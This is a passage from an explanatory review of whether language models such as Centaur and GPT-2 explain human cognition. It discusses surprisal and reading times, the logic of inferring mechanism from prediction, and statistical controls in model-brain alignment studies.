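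They also asked whether such a match requires training on human choices. They gave five general-purpose chat models a file describing the rewards in the task, which the models could consult. The best of them, based on Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54 and the worst 0.58 (lower is better), compared with Centaur's published 0.51 and the specialised model's 0.61.

This result doesn't show that Centaur's training was unnecessary. The companies' services did not reliably provide probabilities, so the researchers asked for each choice 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the human one. They used a setting at which a model should nearly always repeat its most probable answer, so these counts are a poor substitute for its probabilities. When they removed the current round's reward from the file, the scores of the two models they tested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about as bad as guessing. Centaur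 receives that reward only after predicting the choice, so the chat models' good scores seem to depend on information that Centaur did not have.

### From a predictor to a theory

Centaur's developers have accepted part of the criticism. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Marcel Binz, says that models of this kind may rely on shortcuts and may fail in experiments unlike those used in training. The researchers still maintain that such models can produce data that are often hard to tell from human behaviour. They mention recent versions of Centaur and a larger dataset in preparation. The dataset will cover more kinds of experiment and include participants' age, gender, nationality and answers to psychiatric questionnaires. For now, they recommend using these models to generate hypotheses and checking the results against people.

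Binz and colleagues had already shown how this might work. In one experiment, people saw ratings of two products by four experts, whose accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%, and chose the product they thought was better. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One explanation it produced was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, when the ratings are tied, follow the most accurate expert.

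They turned this suggestion into an equation and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

Lower values are better. The new rule had an AIC of 181.7, which was better than three older theories but much worse than Centaur's 72.5. Many choices were therefore predictable in a way that the rule had missed. The researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings when a more accurate expert supported it. They replaced the strict rule with a mixture:

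value = σ × (expert score) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

The expert score gives 1 point for a positive rating from the best expert, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the others. The model multiplies this score by σ and the number of positive ratings by 1 − σ, then adds the two. Suppose that the first and last experts like product A, and all except the first like product B. A has an expert score of 1.125 and two positive ratings, while B has 0.875 and three. With a σ of 0.9, A is worth 1.21 and B 1.09, so a person would lean towards A. With a σ of 0.5, A is worth 1.56 and B 1.94, so they would lean towards B. This model had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and is easy to understand.

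Centaur helped by showing which choices a better theory should predict. It could do this without working like a mind, but because it relies on earlier choices, it might sometimes lead researchers to a person's habits when they are looking for a general rule. The experiment was also small, with fewer than 100 participants, and the researchers scored the improved model on the same choices that had suggested the improvement. They fitted that model to each person separately, which they did not do with Centaur. Testing on a new group of participants would be fairer.

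The method could also help research on reading. The version of GPT-2 that Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned on garden-path sentences predicts much of the slowdown that ordinary surprisal misses. Psycholinguists could look for the words where its predictions of reading time improve most on those from ordinary surprisal. They could then try to explain how readers revise a sentence with a rule that predicts the reading times for those words equally well.

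## When does predicting behaviour count as explaining it?

Claims that language models read, remember or choose as people do usually rely on the same inference:

1. A model with the human mechanism would predict human data.
2. This model predicts human data.
3. Therefore, this model has the human mechanism.

A model that predicts human behaviour doesn't necessarily share the mechanism behind it, because a model with a different mechanism might predict the same data. Inferring a shared mechanism from successful prediction is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that research comparing neural networks with brains often invites this mistake. They give the example of two clocks that look identical and tell the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on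 a microchip. Someone who inferred the mechanism from the behaviour might wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for cases like this, where very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

A model can predict human data without having the human mechanism. GPT-2's surprisal predicts how long people take to read ordinary text, yet GPT-2 can copy a repeated passage almost perfectly, which people can't do. The argument would be valid if its first step were reversed to say that any model that predicts human data has the human mechanism, but that premise is false.

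Guest and Martin also point out that researchers treat models' successes and failures differently. Some image-recognition networks match human judgements well but label a picture of a panda "gibbon" after changes to the image no person would notice. Researchers usually respond by proposing changes to the network or its training, and rarely conclude that such networks are unlike people.

### How much is a successful prediction worth?

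A prediction can be evidence for a mechanism without proving it. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. If M stands for shared mechanism and S for shared statistics, then:

P(M | result) = P(result | M) × P(M) / [P(result | M) × P(M) + P(result | S) × P(S)]

Suppose shared mechanism and shared statistics are the only two explanations, and a researcher initially gives shared mechanism a probability of 0.2. The researcher then finds that a model's surprisal correlates with reading times. The correlation might have a probability of 0.9 under shared mechanism and 0.8 under shared statistics (all these numbers are invented). The probability of shared mechanism rises only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 0.22, because the correlation was likely under either explanation.

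Suppose a different result has a probability of 0.6 under shared mechanism but only 0.1 under shared statistics. Starting again from 0.2, the probability of shared mechanism rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 0.6. This result is less likely than the correlation under either explanation, but it is much stronger evidence because shared statistics would rarely produce it.

About 15 independent results of the first kind would have the same effect as one of the second. But correlations in 15 collections of text would not be independent, because if shared statistics produced the first correlation, they would probably produce the others too. The many datasets in which surprisal predicts reading times are therefore good evidence that predictability matters to readers, but weak evidence that readers and models work alike.

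If the second result doesn't appear, the probability of a shared mechanism falls from 0.2 to 0.10, and if the ordinary correlation doesn't appear, it falls to 0.11. The ordinary correlation is the easier test, so passing it raises the probability very little, but failing it lowers the probability almost as much as failing the harder one. Researchers who count successes and explain away failures will therefore become too confident that the mechanism is shared.

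The calculation assumes that both explanations are precise enough to give each result a probability. Guest and Martin accept inference to the best explanation in principle but doubt that researchers yet have good explanations to choose from. "Shared mechanism" is especially vague because it does not specify what the model and the person are supposed to share.

### What would have to match?

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system such as the brain. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Surprisal theory makes a computational claim, that readers update the probabilities of different interpretations. The algorithmic question is whether they keep many interpretations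 open or choose one and repair it when it fails. The implementation question is how neurons do either.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same process. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, mentions the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). One program works forwards and remembers the last two numbers. Another works backwards and recalculates each earlier number whenever it needs it. Both give 55 as the tenth number, but the first program needs 8 additions and the second needs 54. For the twentieth number, they need 18 and 6,764.

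Anyone who timed the two programs could tell them apart, even though their answers never differ. Psychologists use response times in the same way, to distinguish mental processes that produce the same answers. But surprisal does not measure how long a model takes. It is measured in bits, which the researcher later converts into milliseconds. A Transformer passes every word through the same layers, so it does about as much work on "break" as on "raise".

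Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call such a conversion a linking hypothesis. A model may fit human data well under one linking hypothesis and poorly under another, so they argue that any claim of agreement is about both the model and the linking hypothesis. Some researchers now compare human response times with how much text a reasoning model writes before it answers. Text length is closer to a measure of the model's own work, but Shah and colleagues warn that the written reasoning can misrepresent what produced the answer.

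### Five roles for a model

People who disagree about whether language models are "cognitive models" often have different uses in mind. Each use involves a different claim, and different evidence would count against it.

| Role | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring instrument | The model's numbers measure a property of the text, such as a word's predictability | More accurate measurements give different results |
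| Stand-in for participants | Its responses can replace people's in a certain kind of study | People respond differently under the conditions of that study |
| Proof of what is learnable | A system can learn something from text without a particular built-in rule | The model learned a shortcut, or had help that children lack |
| Proxy for a theory | Its behaviour shows what the theory predicts | The behaviour comes from features that are not part of the theory |
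| Mechanism | Its representations and steps correspond to people's | Its steps differ from people's even where its outputs match |

Most research on surprisal and reading times uses the language model as an instrument. Resnik accepts this use but argues that language models are poor models of human language processing at all three of Marr's levels. The garden-path experiments used GPT-2 as a proxy for surprisal theory, so its failure could count against either the theory or the model. Researchers could use a version fine-tuned to predict memorability to choose sentences for an experiment, as long as the new sentences resemble the ones it was trained on.

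*Modelling Language* (2024) argues against the view that a language model only models the text it learned from, because developers discourage memorisation and the model therefore has to learn patterns that also hold in text it has not seen. This is a good reason to treat it as a model of more than its training text, but learning those patterns does not make it a model of the people who wrote the text.

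### Should psychology aim to predict?

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that psychologists' heavy focus on explaining behaviour has produced intricate theories with little or unknown ability to predict it. They recommend borrowing methods from machine learning and expect that more attention to prediction will eventually improve understanding too. They have a point, because a theory that sounds convincing but makes no accurate predictions may be wrong, and without predictions nobody will find out.

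Others think this gives up too much. In the subtitle of *When prediction replaces explanation*, Knauff, Butz and colleagues (2026) call this replacement "a threat to psychological science". Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns against using a model built for prediction as if it were an explanation. Such models are often biased on purpose because this helps them predict new data. For example, the ridge regression that predicted which nouns people would remember shrinks its weights. This improves its predictions, but anyone who read the weights as the true influence of each feature would be misled.

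These positions are compatible if researchers keep the two aims apart. *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science* describes a problem with each approach. Experiments on causes often show that a factor has some effect, but not how much it matters or how it combines with others. Predictive models learn how factors combine, but the patterns they learn may not be causal and may fail when conditions change. Centaur had the second problem when it had to make its own choices. The garden-path experiments avoided the first problem by comparing the size of the slowdown with the size that surprisal predicted.

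### What a model can show to be possible

A model can be informative even if it works nothing like a person. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show how something could happen, from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that makes it happen.

One of their examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of tokens sit on a grid, and a token moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even if tokens move only when fewer than about a third of their neighbours match, the grid becomes segregated. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice or systematic discrimination, though it does not explain why any actual city is segregated.

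Researchers can use language models to test similar claims about what is necessary for learning language. Many linguists have argued that children could not learn complex grammar from what they hear unless they were born with strong expectations about language. If a network without such expectations learned the grammar from similar input, this claim would be false, even if children learn differently.

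Large models learn from thousands of times more words than a child hears, so their input is not similar to a child's. This objection applies less to networks trained on 100 million words or fewer. Suzuki and Sugawara report that some of these networks did about as well as much larger models on tests of grammar and language understanding. However, many of the best ones went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times, so their experience was still unlike a child's.

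The evidence about grammar is also mixed. Suzuki and Sugawara describe one study in which many models did poorly on several complex constructions and another in which models trained to follow instructions mostly judged such constructions correctly.

Researchers also disagree about "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow. Some critics argue that a model that learns these as easily as real languages reveals little about people. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible variant of English in one study was harder for the models to learn than English. They add that people in an earlier experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as real Italian, so the critics may be holding models to a standard that people don't meet.

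Suzuki and Sugawara adopt two conditions from the philosophy of neuroscience for a model to count as an actual explanation rather than a possible one. The model must receive the same kind of input as people and predict their behaviour broadly. Its internal activity must also map onto the brain's in the same way that one person's brain activity maps onto another's. They conclude that current language models do not meet these conditions. The models fail to predict how hard garden-path sentences are, and neuroscientists do not yet know the stages of language processing well enough to judge a mapping.

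Suzuki and Sugawara place models on a continuum between possible and actual explanations. But having many possible explanations doesn't give us an actual one. Each can show that some assumption is unnecessary without establishing what people do.

### Do hard problems have similar solutions?

Futrell and Mahowald think language models can do more than show what is possible. They compare these models to the model systems that biologists study, and expect them to provide good hypotheses about how the brain handles language. They argue, in part, that different systems facing the same hard problem tend to arrive at similar solutions. If so, a researcher should start with a probability of shared mechanism well above 0.2, and the same experimental results would support a stronger conclusion.

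Resnik doubts that two systems facing the same problem will solve it in the same way. Sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik also thinks language consists of several distinct problems, which makes it less likely that two systems will solve them all in the same way. Biologists study tumours in mice and influenza in ferrets because they already know that mice share the relevant cancer genes with humans and that ferrets have similar lungs, not because the animals behave like people. With language models, however, researchers would be using the model to find out whether the mechanism is shared.

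Resnik then imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become excellent conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. Resnik asks why we should expect those brains to work like ours, and calls the usual answer the "argument from amazingness", which holds that anything that does something so human so well must work in a human way.

Futrell and Mahowald would still want to examine the aliens. They reply that dolphin scientists who got sharks to study would learn a lot, including which of their assumptions about catching prey were wrong. They also believe that people process sounds, grammar and meaning together, so language may be less divided than Resnik thinks.

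The reply about sharks is a good reason to study language models, but anyone who makes it grants much of Resnik's point, because sharks would be useful to dolphin scientists even if the two animals shared no relevant mechanism. Whether networks and brains arrive at similar solutions is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between parts of language.

Frank and Goodman (2025), in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, suggest making the comparison between models and people fairer by training models on a human-scale amount of input and testing them with careful experiments. Current models can process stimuli similar to those that people receive, which most earlier cognitive models could not. Frank and Goodman argue that such models can help to explain behaviour as well as predict it.

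One difficulty is that models and people often receive stimuli that are less similar than they seem. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note that Centaur's developers turned experiments with pictures and time limits into text, but did not test people on the text versions. We don't know whether people would behave the same way in both. This is less of a problem in reading studies, where models and people receive the same sentences.

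Michael Frank also co-wrote a more cautious review with Shah and colleagues. They argue that a close fit to behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, and that success with a single model shows at most that something is possible. Requiring a close fit may be too strict for a model that is only partly right. For example, giving networks a fading memory made them more like people in that respect but worse at predicting reading times, possibly because they were still unlike people in other ways.

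### Does a theory have to rule things out?

Orr and colleagues object that Centaur could have learned almost any regular pattern. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve over time, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. If the training data had shown such patterns, Centaur would probably have learned to predict them. Its success therefore does little to explain why human memory works as it does. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur is on the way to becoming a model of behaviour without cognition.

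This is a fair objection to the general method, but a trained model makes definite predictions that can be wrong. For example, Centaur failed to adapt as a person would when a different slot machine became the better one. It is hard to know what such a failure refutes, since developers can retrain the model on more data without changing any assumption about the mind.

Golan, Taylor and colleagues offer a possible answer in the title of a 2023 commentary, which describes deep neural networks as "a language for expressing computational hypotheses" rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, the theory lies in the choices researchers make when they build a network. The experiment on fading memory took this approach, using paired networks to test one specific idea. Centaur, by contrast, was not built to test any particular idea about memory or choice.

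Guest and colleagues (2026), in *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof*, go further, arguing that we should not expect cognitive models to provide numerical predictions at all. They say that a cognitive model is meant to connect theory and data, and should not be confused with a statistical model fitted to observations. Their argument holds for many useful models, such as Schelling's grid, which doesn't predict anything about a particular city.

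However, numerical predictions have been valuable in research on reading. If researchers had tested only the direction of the garden-path effect, surprisal theory would have passed, and nobody would have noticed how much of the slowdown it fails to predict. A theory can be useful without predicting numbers, but its errors are easier to find if it does.

### Reasons that sound right

Chat models can predict a choice and give a reason for it. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting what people choose, producing a plausible rationale, and identifying what actually led to the choice. A system could predict the choice and write a convincing rationale without identifying what led to it.

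Suppose a model predicts that someone will refuse a bet with an even chance of winning or losing £10, and explains that the person is loss-averse, meaning that losses hurt more than equal gains please. The person might instead dislike any uncertainty, and the model's rationale would sound just as good if that were true. A choice between £10 for certain and an even chance of £20 or nothing could separate these explanations. Someone who dislikes uncertainty should take the certain £10, while someone who only dislikes losses has no reason to prefer it, because neither option involves a loss.

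Wang would credit a model with explaining behaviour only if researchers specify what the model is supposed to identify, such as sensitivity to losses, and give it a test that a model that only produces plausible stories would fail. Even then, Wang would credit it only for the kind of task and people they tested.

Some people say this is unfair to models, since humans often give mistaken reasons for their own choices. Wang agrees that humans do this, but notes that psychologists don't take those reasons at face value; they treat them as data to check against other evidence. Others say that a rationale is an explanation if it helps the reader. Wang doesn't object to this use of the word, as long as nobody takes the rationale as evidence of what caused the choice.

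### Facts and definitions

Experiments can settle some of these disputes, such as whether networks learn grammar from as many words as a child hears, whether they develop steps like those in the brain, and whether their predictions hold under new conditions. Other disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on the results, including one among linguists about what an explanation is. Suzuki and Sugawara point out that some linguists dismiss language models because they predict without explaining, while others would let them replace older theories because they predict better.

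Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objects to judging models by whether they conform to a particular theory of language. If a model uses language well without conforming to minimalist syntax, a theory developed by Noam Chomsky, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". This conclusion depends on what the theory is supposed to explain. The model's success would refute the claim that nothing can use language without such a syntax, but not the claim that people have one.

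Researchers disagree in a similar way about whether a theory needs a mechanism. Orr and colleagues call mechanism "the bedrock of theory in cognition". In their view, a model that proposes no cognitive mechanism cannot become a theory of cognition, however well it predicts behaviour. Futrell and Mahowald think a theory can describe a real pattern even if that pattern does not correspond to any single mechanism. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although most have never thought about it, and probably no single thing in their heads is that belief. Knowing what people believe still helps us predict what they will do.

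Surprisal could be a pattern of this kind. It could help to explain reading times by Futrell and Mahowald's standard, even if nothing in the brain calculates the probability of a word. But by Orr and colleagues' standard, it would only describe those times until someone identified the process that slows the reader down.

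## Which controls separate shared statistics from shared mechanisms?

Two measurements can agree because something else affects both. Suppose that word frequency correlates at 0.7 with a model's score for each word and at 0.7 with how fast people read it, and that the model and the readers have nothing else in common. The scores and the reading speeds will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which could easily look like a sign of similar processing. A partial correlation estimates what remains when frequency stays constant:

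partial r = (r_MH − r_MF × r_HF) / √[(1 − r_MF²) × (1 − r_HF²)]

Here M is the model's score, H is the human measure and F is frequency. In the example, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49, so the partial correlation is zero. If the model's score and the human measure had correlated at 0.60, the partial correlation would be about 0.22.

The calculation assumes researchers can measure frequency perfectly, but counts from a body of text only approximate how often readers have met a word. If the counts have a reliability of 0.8, they correlate with each score at 0.63 instead of 0.7. The partial correlation is then 0.16, although frequency is still the only thing the model and the readers share. With thousands of words, a correlation of that size would be highly significant. Even a partial correlation that measurement error doesn't explain could come from another influence that nobody measured. Statistical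 adjustment alone therefore can't separate shared statistics from shared mechanisms, and researchers also need to change what they test and how.

### Simple baselines

One control is to test a model that has the statistics but lacks the proposed mechanism. If n-gram counts predict reading times as well as a Transformer does, the Transformer's fit isn't evidence of anything that n-grams lack. Another control is to compare the trained network with an untrained one that has the same design but random weights, which shows how much of the fit depends on learning. The untrained network still receives the text, so its vectors can carry simple information such as sentence length.

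Research on predicting brain activity shows how much such controls matter. Neuroscientists record people's brains as they read or listen, then fit a regression that predicts the recordings from a language model's vectors for the same text. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and others tested 43 models this way on three datasets. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, did best, and in one dataset it accounted for all the variation that any model could explain. Untrained Transformers also did surprisingly well, and the team took this as a sign that the Transformer design makes processing more brain-like.

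Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, looked for simpler explanations. They measured how much of a model's success a set of simple features could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of simple features) / R² of the model

If the simple features and the model each explain 4.0% of the variation and together explain 4.6%, they share 3.4 percentage points, so the simple features account for 85% of the model's success. Most of the analysis concerned two experiments in which people read short passages in a brain scanner. Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98% of the untrained GPT-2 XL's success in one experiment and 100% in the other. Random position vectors give sentences at the same place in different passages similar representations, and longer sentences produce larger sums when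 researchers add up the word vectors.

Training improved the model's predictions of brain activity, but simple features also explained much of that improvement. Length, position and word vectors that ignore context accounted for 81% and 90% of the trained model's success in predicting brain activity. That success was small, since GPT-2 XL explained only 3 to 4% of the variation.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more models and examined all three datasets in detail. In every dataset, more than 80% of GPT-2 XL's success was accounted for by position, the rate at which words arrived and, for the passages, context-free word vectors. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved predictions at only about 3% of the brain locations in the passage data and 5% of the electrodes in a dataset of single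 sentences.

Controlling for word position can also remove activity related to comprehension. In the single-sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of the sentence. Position predicts this rise, but so would a correct account of comprehension. Hadidi and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the position signal reflects position itself or comprehension.

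### New people, new items, new passages

Centaur's main test used new participants in familiar experiments. A lookup table can pass a test like that. A table of one group's average memory scores for 2,500 sentences would predict another group's scores for those sentences fairly well, but it couldn't predict scores for sentences it doesn't contain. Testing on new sentences as well as new people rules out such a table.

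Even when a regression is tested on new items, they may be too similar to the ones used to fit it. The scanner's signal changes slowly, so neighbouring measurements resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Schrimpf's team and several later teams shuffled their data before dividing it, so some sentences from a passage were used to fit the regression and others from the same passage were used to test it.

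To test the effect of shuffling the data, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no language. It gives similar vectors to sentences in the same passage and unrelated vectors to sentences in different passages. On shuffled data, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, its score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

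After the change, the layers of GPT-2 XL that had best predicted brain activity in the passage data tended to predict it worst. Schrimpf's team had also reported that models better at predicting the next word were better at predicting brain activity, and had interpreted this as evidence that the brain works by prediction. Among models that use context, this correlation was no longer significant in any of the three datasets when each model's vectors were extracted in the way that suited it best.

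Related words create a similar problem in studies of anticipation. A model's vector for a word can predict brain activity from before the word begins. This could be because the listener expected the word, or because the vector also reflects what tends to come before it. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed published recordings and concluded that the effect is not evidence that the brain activates words in advance. The journal's editors called the findings valuable but the supporting evidence incomplete.

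A language model may also have seen the test items during its original training, and no way of splitting the human data can fix this. Famous garden-path sentences appear in textbooks, often with an explanation of why readers struggle, and published datasets may include the human scores. Memorised sentences get artificially low surprisal, and a chat model trained on a description of an experiment can reproduce its result. For openly documented models, researchers can search the training text for the items. Otherwise, they can write new items after the model's release and keep them offline until the tests are over.

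New items rule out memory for those exact sentences but not knowledge of the effect, because a model that has read about garden-path sentences can recognise a new one. Comparing new and published items of the same type would help. If the model matches people only on the published items, it has probably memorised them.

### How far does the correction reach?

In *Open reviews* (2025), a neuroscientist who works on such predictions agreed that shuffling had undermined the 2021 results but warned against dismissing the whole field. Many teams had always held out continuous stretches of data for testing. The three datasets behind the 2021 results were also small, with ten, five and five participants, and two of them used rather artificial texts. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had found a link between how well models predict the next word and how well they predict brain activity in much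 larger samples. They scanned about 100 people and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 95.

In the published version, Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They reviewed 28 studies of other recordings, only one of which had shuffled its data. They describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

Some correlations between models and brains have survived further checks. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* still found correlations after reducing the vectors to fewer dimensions, which makes a chance fit less likely, and found them only for models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found correlations in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But in that study,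 surprisal did not reproduce the rise and fall across a model's layers in how well they predicted brain activity, which counts against next-word prediction as the main explanation for the match. A stable link between words and brain activity would explain these results without a shared mechanism.

### How well could any model do?

A low correlation between a model's predictions and human data may mean that the model is wrong or that the data are noisy. The sentence memorability scores have a reliability of 0.72, so even a perfect model would not be expected to correlate with them above √0.72, or about 0.85. A model with a correlation of 0.60 therefore reaches about 70% of the expected maximum.

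Differences between conditions usually have a lower ceiling than the scores themselves. Suppose that memory for each sentence has a reliability of 0.8 in both of two conditions, and that scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.6. If both vary equally, the reliability of the difference is:

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

Even a perfect model of the difference would then correlate with the measured difference at only about 0.7, so the contrasts that best separate theories need more participants than a simple ranking of sentences does.

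Reaching the ceiling shows only that a model captures what is predictable in those data, and a flawed test can make a model appear to reach it. GPT-2 XL's perfect score in 2021 came from shuffled data. Centaur exceeded its estimated ceiling because the estimate ignored the information in people's earlier choices.

It should also be possible to pass a strict test. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, required models to beat several scrambled versions of themselves, reproduce the pattern of similarities between human brains and pass other checks. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. Jia then checked whether brains could pass part of the test. In one dataset, comparisons of brain patterns between recording sessions passed on all nine summary measures, but in a second dataset, comparisons between people passed on none. We can therefore learn little about the models from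 their failure in the second dataset. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), the same researcher tested only whether models predicted brain activity better than the controls did, and 67 of 432 comparisons passed.

Researchers can also test whether their method identifies the right model when they already know which one produced the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* did this with 20 vision models, each adjusted to fit 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. It generated artificial judgements from one model at a time, then fitted all 20 to them. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the judgements. A regression with hundreds of adjustable weights can make very different models look alike, so psycholinguists who map vectors to reading times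 or memory scores should run the same check.

### Taking information away and making explanations disagree

If a model predicts people equally well without information that the task requires, its success didn't depend on that information. This is why testing Centaur without instructions was informative. If the predictions get worse, the model may have been using the information, though perhaps not as people do, or the altered text may be so unusual that the model does badly on it for other reasons.

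Researchers can often learn more by keeping the material natural and choosing cases where the rival explanations predict different results. Shah and colleagues point out that a model can fit the data well overall and still fail on the few comparisons that motivated the experiment. Surprisal failed in this way on garden-path sentences. Brain researchers have also chosen cases where explanations differ to separate the effects of a sentence's words from those of its structure.

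Researchers at the University of Melbourne scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences, in six sets of 18. Sentences in a set shared many words, sometimes in different roles. For example, the cameraman, the director and the equipment might swap places as the one who acts, the one who receives and the thing that changes hands. The researchers measured how similar each pair of sentences was according to a model and to the pattern of brain activity, then correlated the two. The table shows the average correlations in the brain's language areas for pairs from the same set, along with correlations with similarity ratings from about 500 other people.

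| Model | Brain activity | Similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of context-free word vectors | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Word vectors sorted by role in the sentence | 0.07 | 0.70 |

Across all 5,778 pairs, by contrast, every model correlated positively with brain activity, and the Transformers did no better than averaged word vectors. Most of those pairs shared few words, so a model could succeed by distinguishing the meanings of individual words. The carefully chosen pairs show that the Transformers' sentence vectors give too little weight to who did what.

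The Transformers may still have the information, because a single vector for a whole sentence may hide it. They also matched people's ratings almost as well as the best model did. The best correlation with brain activity was only 0.07, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a match based on words alone than for any particular account of sentence structure.

### Models that differ in one respect

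Published language models differ in size, design, training text and accuracy, so if one fits human data better, researchers cannot tell from the comparison which difference is responsible. They can learn more by training pairs of networks that differ in a single feature, as Thamma and Heilbron did with fading memory.

It is easy to train the two networks on the same text but harder to match their accuracy. A design that learns faster will predict words better after the same amount of text, and fit to reading times depends on accuracy. Stopping both networks at the same accuracy solves this problem, but one will have trained on more text. Researchers should therefore save copies throughout training and compare the networks both at equal accuracy and after equal training. If one design fits human data better in both comparisons, the design is the likely reason. Researchers also need to train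 each design from several random starting points to show that the difference isn't luck.

The choice of which token vectors to use can also favour one model design. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the last token in a sentence can draw on the whole sentence. BERT-like models process text in both directions, so information about the whole sentence is less likely to be concentrated in the last token's vector. When Hadidi and colleagues used only the last token's vector from each sentence in the passage data, left-to-right Transformers significantly outperformed two-way ones in 51% of comparisons. When they averaged or summed the vectors of all the tokens, the figure fell below 10%.

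A matched comparison shows that a feature of a model affects its fit to human data. People could still produce the same behaviour without that feature, so the next step is to change the process in both models and people.

### Changing the model and the person

Removing attention heads shows which parts a language model needs for a task, but it provides no evidence about people. A paired intervention disrupts both a human process and the part of the model that supposedly corresponds to it. If the correspondence is real, people and the model should get worse on the same items.

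Andrea de Varda and others reported in 2025 that the amount of text reasoning models write before answering predicts how long people take on the same problems. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether that text serves the same function as human thinking time. They made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write more, less or nothing before answering on six of the tasks, and its accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit ones.

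Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions. If so, the original correlation reflects shared statistics. But their experiment changed only the model. A matching experiment would give people less time on the same problems. If people's accuracy also held up on five of the six tasks, the model's result would no longer be evidence against a similarity between models and people.

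An intervention's side effects can also make its results hard to interpret. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict words. The models became worse at language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, and the paper concluded that good language performance depends on alignment with the brain. But brain activity varies with the meaning of what people read, so the training may have removed information about meaning that any system would need for those tasks.

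### Word pieces and single collections

These controls depend on accurate scores, and a word's surprisal depends on how it is calculated. GPT-2 usually includes the space before a word in that word's first token. Suppose it gives the token for "car", with its space, a probability of 0.02, and half of that probability belongs to longer words such as "carpet" or "cars". The complete word "car" then has a probability of 0.01 and a surprisal of 6.6 bits, but the token's probability alone gives 5.6. The missing bit is added to the next word's surprisal, because the space before that word shows that "car" has ended.

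Kiegeland and colleagues used GPT-2 and the eye movements of 46 people reading English to test whether the definition of a word affects how well surprisal predicts reading behaviour. Surprisal improved predictions of gaze duration and total reading time however they defined a word. It improved predictions for first fixations when they counted the space after a word as part of the word, but not when they counted the space before it. A claim about the earliest stage of reading could therefore depend on which space the analyst counts as part of a word.

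Punctuation causes a similar problem. The comma in "1,000" belongs to the number, while the one in "end, he said" separates two clauses. Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out every word next to a punctuation mark, but readers pause around commas. Kiegeland and colleagues warn against comparing gains in log-likelihood across units, because the observations and controls change with the unit. Researchers should choose the unit before seeing the results and check whether their conclusion holds under a reasonable alternative.

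The choice of text can matter as much. Larger models predicted reading times better for one Chinese collection and worse for another. Model rankings can also differ between sets of brain data. When Hadidi and colleagues left out models that ignore context and held out continuous stretches of data, the rankings matched between datasets in only one of nine tests. With shuffled data, they matched every time. Testing on several collections therefore gives little protection if researchers make the same mistake with all of them.

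### A study of sentence memory

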